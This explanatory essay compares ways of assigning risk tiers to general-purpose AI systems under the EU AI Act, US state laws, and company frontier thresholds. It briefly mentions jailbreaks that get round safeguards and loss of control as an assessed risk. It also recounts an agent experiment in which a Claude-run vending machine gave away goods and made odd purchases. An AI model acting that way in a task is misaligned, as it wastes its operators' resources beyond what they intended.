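# How to classify the risk of general-purpose AI systems

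## Risk tiers and AI systems with many uses

A risk tier is a level, in a law or in a company's own safety policy, that determines which duties apply to an AI system. The best-known tiers are those of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four of them. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It allows high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams, only if the provider manages the risks, keeps technical documentation, arranges for human oversight and makes the system accurate and secure. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) places chatbots and deepfakes one level below these uses, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Spam filters and the AI in video games carry few duties or none.

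A regulator could do without tiers by putting the same duties on everyone, but duties heavy enough for hiring software would be absurd for a spam filter. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that unless every system gets the same treatment, some classification has to come first. On their reading, the Act avoids the worst risks by banning them, reduces others by imposing requirements, and accepts the rest because regulating them would cost more than it gained. (They count three levels, not four, since they do not regard the disclosure duty as a level of its own.)

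Higher risk tiers carry more duties, so companies have a reason to seek a lower tier. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". In one of their examples, a provider counts only the harms it has observed and deliberately collects little data. Its estimates of the probability of harm and of the risk are then both zero.

Assigning a risk tier is fairly simple when a system does one thing, such as scoring credit. But a general-purpose AI system may draft a wedding speech in one conversation and assess a job candidate in the next, and it is far from obvious which use should determine its tier. The question matters in practice because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose systems already cause harm through both deliberate misuse and errors.

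### Hazard, exposure and risk

Hazard is the built-in capacity of a substance or system to cause harm, whatever anyone uses it for. Exposure is how much, how often and in what setting people meet the hazard. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and it depends on both hazard and exposure. Drain cleaner is as corrosive in a locked cupboard as on the kitchen floor, but a toddler is at much greater risk when it is on the floor. Likewise, an AI model that can explain how to grow a pathogen has that capacity whether ten people or ten million can reach it.

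The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), but it does not specify how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues set out three readings. The most familiar is expected risk, which multiplies the probability P of each harmful event E by its severity s and adds up the results.

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

This formula can make a potentially catastrophic system look harmless, because a tiny probability can make the product small. A "severity-first" regulator would instead start with how bad the harm could be, and estimate probability only for systems above a severity threshold. Under the remaining reading, balancing, the regulator also weighs the benefits of the system's purpose and the costs of regulating it. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act combines balancing with severity-first. They cite its ban on police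 use of live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, which applies, with some exceptions, without any estimate of how probable the harm is.

Probability is also hard to pin down, because it depends on what counts as the event. Suppose that one in ten million conversations with an assistant leads to serious harm. The probability per conversation is negligible, but if people hold a billion conversations with it in a year, about a hundred will lead to serious harm, and a year without any is practically impossible. For a product with a very large number of users, the choice between measuring risk per conversation and per year can by itself determine the tier.

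### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The law treats models and systems separately, but the boundary between them is unclear. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and policy documents, and found the existing definitions inconsistent, especially about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and its model was GPT-3.5 when the Italian data protection authority stopped the service in 2023. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures to the system, but Sun and colleagues observe that the personal data at issue may already have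 been embedded in the model, where such a remedy could not affect it.

In the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many products. A general-purpose AI system is a product that is built on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. The provider is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, which may be the same company, is the organisation or person that uses the system for work, such as a hospital or a recruiter. Someone who uses it at home to plan dinner is not a deployer.

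### One assistant under three rules

An assistant built on one large model and available to the public by subscription can draft text and recipes and answer health questions. It can also rank job applicants if a user pastes in their CVs, and discuss dangerous biology, such as what makes one strain of a virus spread faster than another.

As four separate products, these would fall into very different risk tiers. The drafting tool would have to do little more than disclose that it is an AI. The ranking tool would be high-risk, since CV-sorting software is one of the Commission's own examples. The health tool is harder to place. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* gives medical diagnostics as a high-risk case, but many health questions don't involve diagnosis, and some, such as whether a pregnant woman may eat a soft-boiled egg, are also about cooking. Dangerous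 biology is not listed separately among the Commission's examples of high-risk uses. The Act deals with it elsewhere, through the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that the Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as central to systemic risk. In the Act, systemic risk means large-scale risk that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

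But the assistant is one product, and there are three candidate rules for giving it one tier.

The intended-use rule gives a system the tier of the uses its provider intends. The worst-case rule gives it the tier of the most dangerous thing it can do. The aggregation rule gives it a tier computed from the risks of all its uses or components.

Under the intended-use rule, the assistant's tier depends on its "intended purpose", the Act's term for the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the provider sells the assistant as a help with writing and cooking, and its terms rule out recruitment and other high-risk uses, the assistant is in a low tier. If the documents leave those uses open, the same software is high-risk, at least under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports them. Bertuzzi (2025)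 reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable use policies.

The worst-case rule classifies a system by the most harmful use it is capable of, whatever its terms of service allow. If the assistant can give real help with a biological weapon, it belongs in the top tier, even if nearly every subscriber uses it only for harmless tasks such as cooking. If it can only repeat what a school textbook contains, the worst case is instead its use to rank applicants. Whoever applies the rule therefore has to find out what the system can do, rather than rely on its documentation.

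Aggregation needs a figure for each use, and the result may depend on the least reliable one. In an invented example, drafting makes up 90% of an assistant's conversations, health questions 9%, ranking applicants 0.99% and dangerous biology 0.01%. On some common scale, the expected harm of a conversation is 0 for drafting, 1 for health, 5 for ranking and 1,000 for biology. Weighted by share of use, health contributes 0.09, ranking about 0.05 and biology 0.1, for a total of roughly 0.24. If the upper tier starts at 1, the assistant stays below it. But if the biology figure is 100,000 instead of 1,000, the total rises to about 10, far above the threshold, even though the assistant's users and other uses are the same. Gasiola and colleagues list the use of an AI system to create a bioweapon among the events whose probability is especially hard to measure, because it is so rare or has not yet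 happened.

### How the EU came to use two rules

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose AI. It sorted systems by purpose, assuming that each had one. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) described that assumption as a foundation of the draft and argued that general-purpose systems might not fit it. Its evidence included AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on the language model GPT-3. The game nominally had one purpose, but with the right prompts players could use GPT-3's other capabilities.

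Legislators first tried to fit such systems into the existing scheme. In 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, drafted a definition covering any system that its provider intended for "generally applicable functions" such as translation or answering questions. Uuk and colleagues thought this might cover methods as simple as linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They also cited a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their products met the draft definition and another 13% were not sure. A definition this broad is not much use for singling out the systems that can't be classified by purpose.

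The Council and the European Parliament eventually added a separate chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A model falls into the stricter class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, with the amount of computing used in training as a first indicator. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that when a general-purpose model also comes under the high-risk categories, both sets of provisions apply. The assistant's provider could therefore have one set of duties because of what the model can do and another because of what the product is for, but neither classification adds up the risks of the four uses.

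The two tracks also run on different clocks. Duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the start of their enforcement at 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment should have begun to apply on that same day in 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new dates are:

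- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, including recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product safety law, which Annex I lists.

The amendment cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reasons for the postponement. According to the European Parliament briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. If a provider lawfully launched a high-risk system before the relevant date, the new duties generally apply to it only once its design changes significantly. For now, a recruiter can use the assistant to rank applicants without the Act's high-risk requirements applying to either the recruiter or the provider.

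Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and wrote that Brussels had only bought itself time. That seems right for the basic terms, since the definitions of risk, provider, deployer and intended purpose are unchanged in the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But one change affects classification. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose. It also covers systems, however they are marketed, that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and whose providers lack reasonable safeguards. Capability therefore now counts on the systems track as well, though only in this area.

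### Why chemicals are a useful comparison

Chemical regulators have faced a similar problem for much longer. Most countries that classify chemicals draw on the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), a set of internationally agreed rules. The *GHS Companion Guide* (2024) from UNITAR, the United Nations' training and research institute, notes that the GHS is not itself a regulation. But much like a risk tier, a GHS classification has legal consequences. According to a UNITAR leaflet, it can lead to permits, restrictions on manufacture and transport, or a ban on the chemical in certain products.

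The GHS covers mixtures as well as pure substances, and there are far more mixtures than anyone can test. A thousand ingredients can be combined five at a time in more than eight trillion ways, without counting different proportions. A presentation by the United Nations (2017) describes GHS classification as based on available data, with no requirement to retest. AI providers similarly make many products from one model by adding different instructions, tools and filters. The comparison is imperfect because a chemical's classification depends on its intrinsic hazards and leaves out exposure, whereas the AI Act's tiers are meant to track risk.

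## The case for classifying by intended use

The main argument for classifying by intended use is that the harm an AI system does depends heavily on where and why people use it. Software that ranks texts by how well they fit a description is harmless in a library catalogue, but in a recruiter's office it can keep somebody from getting a job. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that assesses the creditworthiness of companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk. If its provider also intends it to evaluate people's personal finances, it is high-risk, even if the statistics behind it are the same. The classification can also depend on whom the deployer is acting for. When an accounting firm uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering, the Commission does not count this as law enforcement,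 because the firm is not acting for the police.

Deployers usually know this context better than providers do. A hospital knows which patients it treats and whether a doctor reads each answer before acting on it, while the company that trained the model generally knows neither. The AI Act makes some use of what deployers know. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that from 2 December 2027 certain deployers of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system, and update the assessment if the relevant circumstances change.

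The rule is also meant to keep duties in proportion. A bakery that writes its newsletter with an assistant should not have to pay for safeguards designed for hiring. The Commission's 2021 proposal based the high-risk tier on intended purpose, as EU product safety law already did. In *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) argued that regulation of these models should likewise focus on concrete high-risk applications and leave the pre-trained model mostly alone. The Council's 2022 draft would have extended high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might serve a high-risk use. Hacker and colleagues thought this would require providers to manage the risks of every such use in advance, a nearly impossible job that only the richest developers could afford to attempt. They still wanted minimum standards for all large generative models, and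 cooperation between the companies along the supply chain.

Another reason is that many of the duties make no sense without a purpose. A high-risk system must be accurate, for instance, but accuracy depends on the task. A provider can test how well a tool picks out qualified nurses, but a test of an assistant's general accuracy wouldn't tell a hospital whether to hire nurses with it. The European Commission therefore gives the intended purpose a role in judging compliance as well as in assigning the tier.

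### How the AI Act sorts systems by purpose

Under Article 3(12) of the Act, a system's intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider sets out. Promotional material, such as a slogan on the provider's website, is evidence of that purpose, as are the technical documents. The Act uses a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses that a provider could expect but that lie outside the intended purpose.

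Article 6 provides two routes into the high-risk tier. Article 6(1) concerns products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under it if the system is such a product or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product.

Article 6(2) refers to Annex III, which names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
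- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes.

The annex lists about 25 use cases across these areas, and only those are high-risk. The Commission can add to the list under certain conditions.

The European Commission treats intended purpose as the only criterion under Annex III, and one listed use among many is enough to make a system high-risk. Having a person approve each decision does not change the purpose, so it does not by itself lower the tier. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, whether or not anyone has yet used it for the listed purpose.

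A system with a purpose listed in Annex III can still fall outside the high-risk tier. Article 6(3) exempts four kinds of task that normally have little influence on the decision. The table gives examples based on the Commission's draft.

| Exempt task | Example that may qualify | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
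| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking completed benefit decisions for deviations | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer needs | Recommending how to decide the case |

A system needs to meet only one of these conditions, and the provider itself judges whether it does. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly but does not ask for a separate assessment of the system's risk. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. A module does not qualify for an exemption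 if it is part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences the decision.

The Act also withdraws the exemptions from any system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Customs software that assesses shipments by container number, route and payment method does not profile anyone. In another of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to find hiring decisions that deviate from its usual pattern. This system could fall under the exemption for detecting patterns, but it stays high-risk because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

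The recruitment use of the assistant described in the previous section therefore splits into smaller tasks. Sorting CVs by the job applied for may be a narrow procedural task. Ranking the applicants is not, and it would normally also involve profiling, so the provider could not use Article 6(3) to take that use out of the high-risk tier.

### When someone changes the purpose

Providers do not control how customers use a system after the sale, so an intended-use rule must also cover customers who find a new use. Article 25(1) of the Act makes a person the provider, with the provider's duties, if they change the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. The same applies to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or that substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.

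If a recruitment agency subscribes to an assistant and uses it to rank applicants, even though the assistant's provider has properly excluded recruitment from its intended uses, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This fits the argument that responsibility should lie with whoever knows the context, since the agency chose the use and knows the jobs and the applicants.

But the agency would have to document and test software whose training data it has never seen. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate and supply the necessary information, including documentation, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A clear exclusion can therefore keep the original provider in a low tier and also leave the agency without the documents it needs. *Regulating AI Agents* describes gaps in information between model providers,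 system providers and deployers, and argues that these gaps are wider for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human oversight.

### When broad marketing makes a system high-risk

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the original deadline of 2 February. Paragraphs 10 to 14 deal with intended purpose, starting with the definition from the Act. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe a system's functions and uses unambiguously, and list the contexts if there are several. Paragraph 13 leaves the assessment to the provider, supervised by national market surveillance authorities, and paragraph 14 is a reminder about Article 25.

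Paragraph 12 matters most for general-purpose systems. It applies when a provider's materials present a system as suitable for almost any setting or task and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses. The European Commission would then treat the high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, and the whole system as high-risk, especially if what the system can do makes those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Ruling out those uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid this if the provider promotes them in its examples or general presentation.

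To keep an assistant out of the high-risk tier, its provider has to exclude recruitment and the other uses in Annex III clearly and concretely, in both its terms and its sales material. If the terms forbid recruitment but a video on the provider's website shows a manager using the assistant to compare CVs, the assistant is probably still high-risk.

The intended-use rule classifies a system by what its provider intends it for, but capability also matters. When the provider leaves the intended use open, classification under paragraph 12 depends on what the system can feasibly do. As assistants improve, more uses become feasible, and a provider that wants to stay in the low tier will have to rule out more of them.

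The Council's 2022 draft of the Act would also have let a provider of a general-purpose system avoid high-risk duties by excluding all high-risk uses. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. Legislators replaced that scheme with the separate chapter on general-purpose models. Critics of paragraph 12 could fairly argue that the Commission is using guidance to restore something legislators left out of the law. In the Commission's favour, the law's definition of intended purpose expressly covers promotional material.

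### Two readings of the draft

Lawyers disagree about how much paragraph 12 changes. DLA Piper starts from the view that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot chooses the specific use and so defines its intended purpose "in the regulatory sense". If that use is high-risk, the user may become the provider under Article 25. The firm thinks the draft largely confirms this. But it also reads paragraph 12 as creating a presumption that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes, which the provider can rebut only by excluding those purposes across all its documents. DLA Piper expects this to be difficult, because many providers advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions.

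These two readings assign the provider's duties to different companies. If the user defines the purpose, an employer who ranks applicants with a general assistant becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the presumption, recruitment was already one of the assistant's purposes, so the employer has not given it a new one. The company that sold the assistant is then the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is only a deployer, with lighter duties.

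The presumption seems closer to the text of the Act. Article 3(12) refers to the use intended "by the provider", and Article 25 refers to modifying a system's purpose, which implies that the system had one before it reached the user. Other law firms also treat the provider's role as primary. In a comment published by Pinsent Masons, the lawyer Horion sees the draft as reaffirming the provider's central role in defining and documenting uses. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) advises that a system may count as high-risk if it isn't clearly limited to exclude high-risk uses, and gives general-purpose systems as the example.

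The guidelines will not be binding even once they are final, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* expects market surveillance authorities to start from them, so a company that departs from them will need a well-documented reason. The Commission extended its consultation by a month, to 23 July 2026, and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

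### What industry and civil society asked for

The strongest objections came from software companies. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents firms that sell software to other businesses, complains in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate the GPAI [general-purpose AI] system category". Paragraph 90 limits the exemptions for parts of larger systems. BSA points out that providers often can't see or control what customers do with a general-purpose system. It wants contract terms and acceptable use policies to count in the classification, with examples of when they are sufficient. It also wants any customer who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use to become the provider under Article 25.

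BSA's complaint about eliminating the category goes too far. A general-purpose system that becomes high-risk is still a general-purpose system, and paragraph 12 gives providers a way to stay out of the high-risk tier. BSA's request for examples is more justified, because paragraphs 10 to 14 give no sample wording that would be sufficient. The serious weakness in BSA's own solution is that it would exempt any system that the provider presents as general-purpose and not specifically designed for a high-risk use. Almost every general assistant fits that description, so providers could keep selling to recruiters while leaving the high-risk duties to them.

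Many small developers build a narrow product, such as a tool for drafting invoices, on another company's large model. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, asks the Commission to confirm that classification follows the product's stated purpose and not the theoretical capabilities of the underlying model. Paragraph 12 seems to grant this already if the developer describes the limits consistently. ACT also wants assurance that ordinary configuration or fine-tuning (further training of a model on a smaller set of data) does not unexpectedly make a customer the provider.

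The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a civil society organisation, is more concerned about systems that escape the high-risk tier. In its response, summarised in CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, it argues that a system which materially influences a decision should never be exempt under Article 6(3), even if it seems to meet one of the four conditions. It also criticises examples in the draft guidance that seem to suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the tier. People tend to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions (automation bias), so a human who formally makes the decision may in practice only confirm what the system suggested.

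CDT Europe also thinks the draft reads several entries in Annex III too narrowly. It would include AI that assesses pupils during a course, since this can shape what they learn as much as a final exam does, and AI that administers tax credits where these affect access to social support. It opposes leaving out systems based on linear or logistic regression, because these simple methods can still be used to decide who gets a loan. This follows from classifying by intended use, since the risk tier should then depend on a system's purpose and not on how sophisticated its method is.

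All three organisations want the Commission to explain when a deployer becomes a provider. CDT Europe notes that a general-purpose model may become high-risk in deployment even if its original provider never intended that. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, so the final version of the current guidelines may not answer this question.

### How medical device law treats several functions

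Medical regulators have classified products with more than one function for years. The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk, according to the manufacturer's intended purpose. If several rules apply to a device, the strictest one governs. Under the text adopted in 2017, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, but it is in class III if the decisions it informs could cause death. An app that informs both kinds of decision is therefore in class III as a whole.

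This resembles the worst-case rule, except that the regulator compares only the purposes that the manufacturer intends. The Court of Justice relied on the manufacturer's intention in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), a case under an older directive. BioSemi sold equipment that recorded electrical activity in the brain, and a competitor argued that it needed certification as a medical device. The court held that certification was not required if the manufacturer had not conceived the product for medical purposes, even if a doctor could use it for diagnosis.

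Similarly, under Annex III of the AI Act, a system with one high-risk purpose is high-risk even if its twenty other purposes are harmless. The medical precedent thus supports the Commission's treatment of systems with several purposes, but it offers less support for paragraph 12, which can add a purpose the provider never mentioned.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach in *Multiple Function Device Products: Policy and Considerations* (2020), treating each distinct purpose of a product as a separate function. Software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. The FDA reviews the functions that count as medical devices and need its review. It does not review the others separately, but it may examine how they affect the safety and effectiveness of the function under review. If the storage function could corrupt the readings that the analysis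 depends on, for example, the manufacturer has to address that risk.

Under the EU approach, an assistant that its provider also sells for recruitment would be high-risk as a whole. A rule modeled on the FDA's method would be more proportionate, because it would apply the high-risk duties only to ranking applicants and not to writing recipes or drafting. But that method works best when the functions are reasonably separate, and in a general-purpose assistant the same model performs all of them. An update meant to make its prose friendlier could also change the rankings, so a reviewer who looked only at the ranking function would still have to follow changes to the rest.

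### Does a general-purpose system have a purpose?

A general-purpose system has many purposes, so the common objection that the intended-use rule can't work because there is no purpose to classify is wrong if taken literally. A pocketknife also has many purposes, and its maker can still decide which ones to advertise. The provider of an assistant doesn't need to list every conceivable use to apply Annex III. It has to go through about 25 use cases and decide whether to support each one or rule it out. This is tedious, but a company that can train a large model can do it.

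More seriously, the answer may reveal little about the risk. If most providers keep advertising their assistants for everything, paragraph 12 puts nearly all of them in the high-risk tier, and the tier no longer distinguishes between them. Each provider would also have to meet the requirements for recruitment, credit, exams and much else at once, which is the burden Hacker and colleagues warned about. If most providers instead exclude every use in Annex III, nearly all assistants land in a low tier. Whether that is safe depends on whether customers respect the exclusions, which can't be determined from documents without looking at actual use.

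Agents add to the difficulty. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the Act tacitly assumes that a provider can set clear limits on a system when it is deployed and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The purpose was clear, and it is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. In a later version at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, the system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, but the stated purpose would not have helped anyone predict them.

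The rule works much better for narrow products, even those that run on a general-purpose model. A provider that sells a tool for ranking job applicants knows what to test, and the buyer knows what the tool is for. ACT's members are in a similar position. The rule causes problems mainly for assistants sold for almost any purpose, because their tier may depend more on how carefully the provider describes them on its website than on how dangerous they are.

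The intended-use rule handles deliberate misuse even less well. No company advertises its assistant for help with biological weapons, and a company can forbid that use without losing customers. Annex III doesn't list that use either. If two providers describe their assistants in the same words, the rule puts both assistants in the same tier, even if only one of them can give a would-be attacker real help.

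## The case for classifying by worst-case capability

Under the worst-case rule, those two assistants would be in different tiers. The argument for this rule is that providers have limited control over how people use their systems. A company with a billion users cannot vet them all. If one user in fifty million wanted to build a biological weapon, that would be twenty people, and an acceptable use policy would not deter them.

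Providers can monitor how people use models on their servers, and they sometimes catch misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its Claude models in ways that could support weapons development. But many scientists have good reasons to ask about pathogens, so a provider will often struggle to tell misuse from research. Once a company publishes a model's parameters for download, it can't monitor how people use the model, because they run their own copies.

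Some harms are also irreversible. A bank that discovers a bias in its credit model can reopen the rejected applications and pay compensation, but nobody can recall a contagious virus. A regulator can start credit software in a low tier and move it up after complaints, whereas with a virus the first mistake could kill thousands of people. Gasiola and colleagues describe this "severity-first" reading of risk, which leads naturally to a rule based on the worst case.

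Safeguards also take time to build, so they have to be in place before anyone tries to misuse the model. Anthropic's policy page (2026) describes protections that the company planned in 2024 for dangerous capabilities: access controls, filters that screen prompts and answers as they appear, slower checks of past conversations, and a rapid response to jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards). To have such protections ready in time, a company has to classify the model before release, when it can test what the model can do but has no record of how people use it.

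This rule puts an assistant that could help with a weapon in a high tier, but its provider may still sell it for uses such as recipes and cover letters, as long as the provider meets the duties for that tier.

### The high-water mark in federal computer security

US federal agencies have applied a worst-case rule to their computer systems for about twenty years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set it out in two standards, FIPS 199 (2004) and FIPS 200 (2006). Under FIPS 199, an agency lists the types of information on a system and gives each type three ratings of low, moderate or high, for the harm that would follow if outsiders read it (confidentiality), someone altered it (integrity) or it became unavailable (availability). The system's rating for each kind of harm is the highest given to any information on it, which NIST calls the high-water mark. Under FIPS 200,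 the highest of the system's three ratings becomes its overall level.

System level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

One of NIST's examples is a power plant whose control system holds sensor readings and routine administrative records. The records are rated low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The readings don't need to be secret, but false or missing readings could be catastrophic, so they are rated high for integrity and availability. The whole system is therefore high-impact, regardless of the probability of an attack, and the agency has to start from the strictest set of security controls.

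NIST justifies the single level by pointing out that the objectives depend on one another. An intruder who can read a password file can soon alter records too. General-purpose models have a similar dependency, since the same parameters produce answers about cooking and about viruses, and a successful jailbreak gives access to both kinds of answer.

The precedent is less helpful for finding the worst case. An agency can list the data it stores, but a provider has to test its model to find out what it can do. An agency can also lower a system's level by moving sensitive data to another machine, whereas it is hard to remove knowledge of virology from a trained model.

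### How the EU identifies models with systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is for the Commission to designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, because it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

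The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens is just above the threshold:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

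The presumption is practical because a developer can calculate whether it will apply before training starts. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments unconvincing, the model stays in the class. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

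For designation, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- results on benchmarks and other tests, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
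- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users.

The last two criteria measure exposure, so the EU's test is not purely a worst-case rule. A model could qualify partly because very many people use it. The EU also defines high-impact capabilities by comparing a model with its most advanced competitors. That is an odd way to measure danger, because a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when another company releases a more capable model.

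Once a model is in the class, its provider has to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, sets out how. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each, decide whether it is acceptable, and if it isn't, add safeguards and assess it again. (The Code lightens some of this work for models similar to one already shown to be safe.)

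These four are a small selection from a larger set. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers and found 13 categories of systemic risk, including discrimination, environmental damage and the concentration of power. Providers must also look for other risks, but a worst-case rule is harder to apply to a slow loss of trust in elections than to a bioweapon, because the loss of trust has no single worst event to test for.

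### What triggers the American state laws

American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, depend on the size of both the training run and the developer. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, but its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow the same pattern. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as similar, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits.

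| Law | Trigger for the main duties | Applies from | Notable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations, or designation | August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
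| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | January 2027 | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

A company's revenue shows whether it can afford to comply, but has little to do with its model's capabilities. If a start-up with revenue of $50 million trained a model as capable as one of OpenAI's, an attacker could do just as much with it, yet California would not require the start-up to publish a safety framework. California's law also has no counterpart to the Commission's power to designate a smaller model.

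Under the state laws, a developer's size and computing budget bring it within the rules, and the developer then does most of the classifying by capability when it decides which dangers its framework should cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both California's law and the EU Code, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

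### Company thresholds

The leading developers set separate thresholds for each domain, so a model can be in a high tier for biology and a low one for cyberattacks. In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI set nearly the same thresholds. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, is the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic describes it as functionally replacing the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of such weapons.

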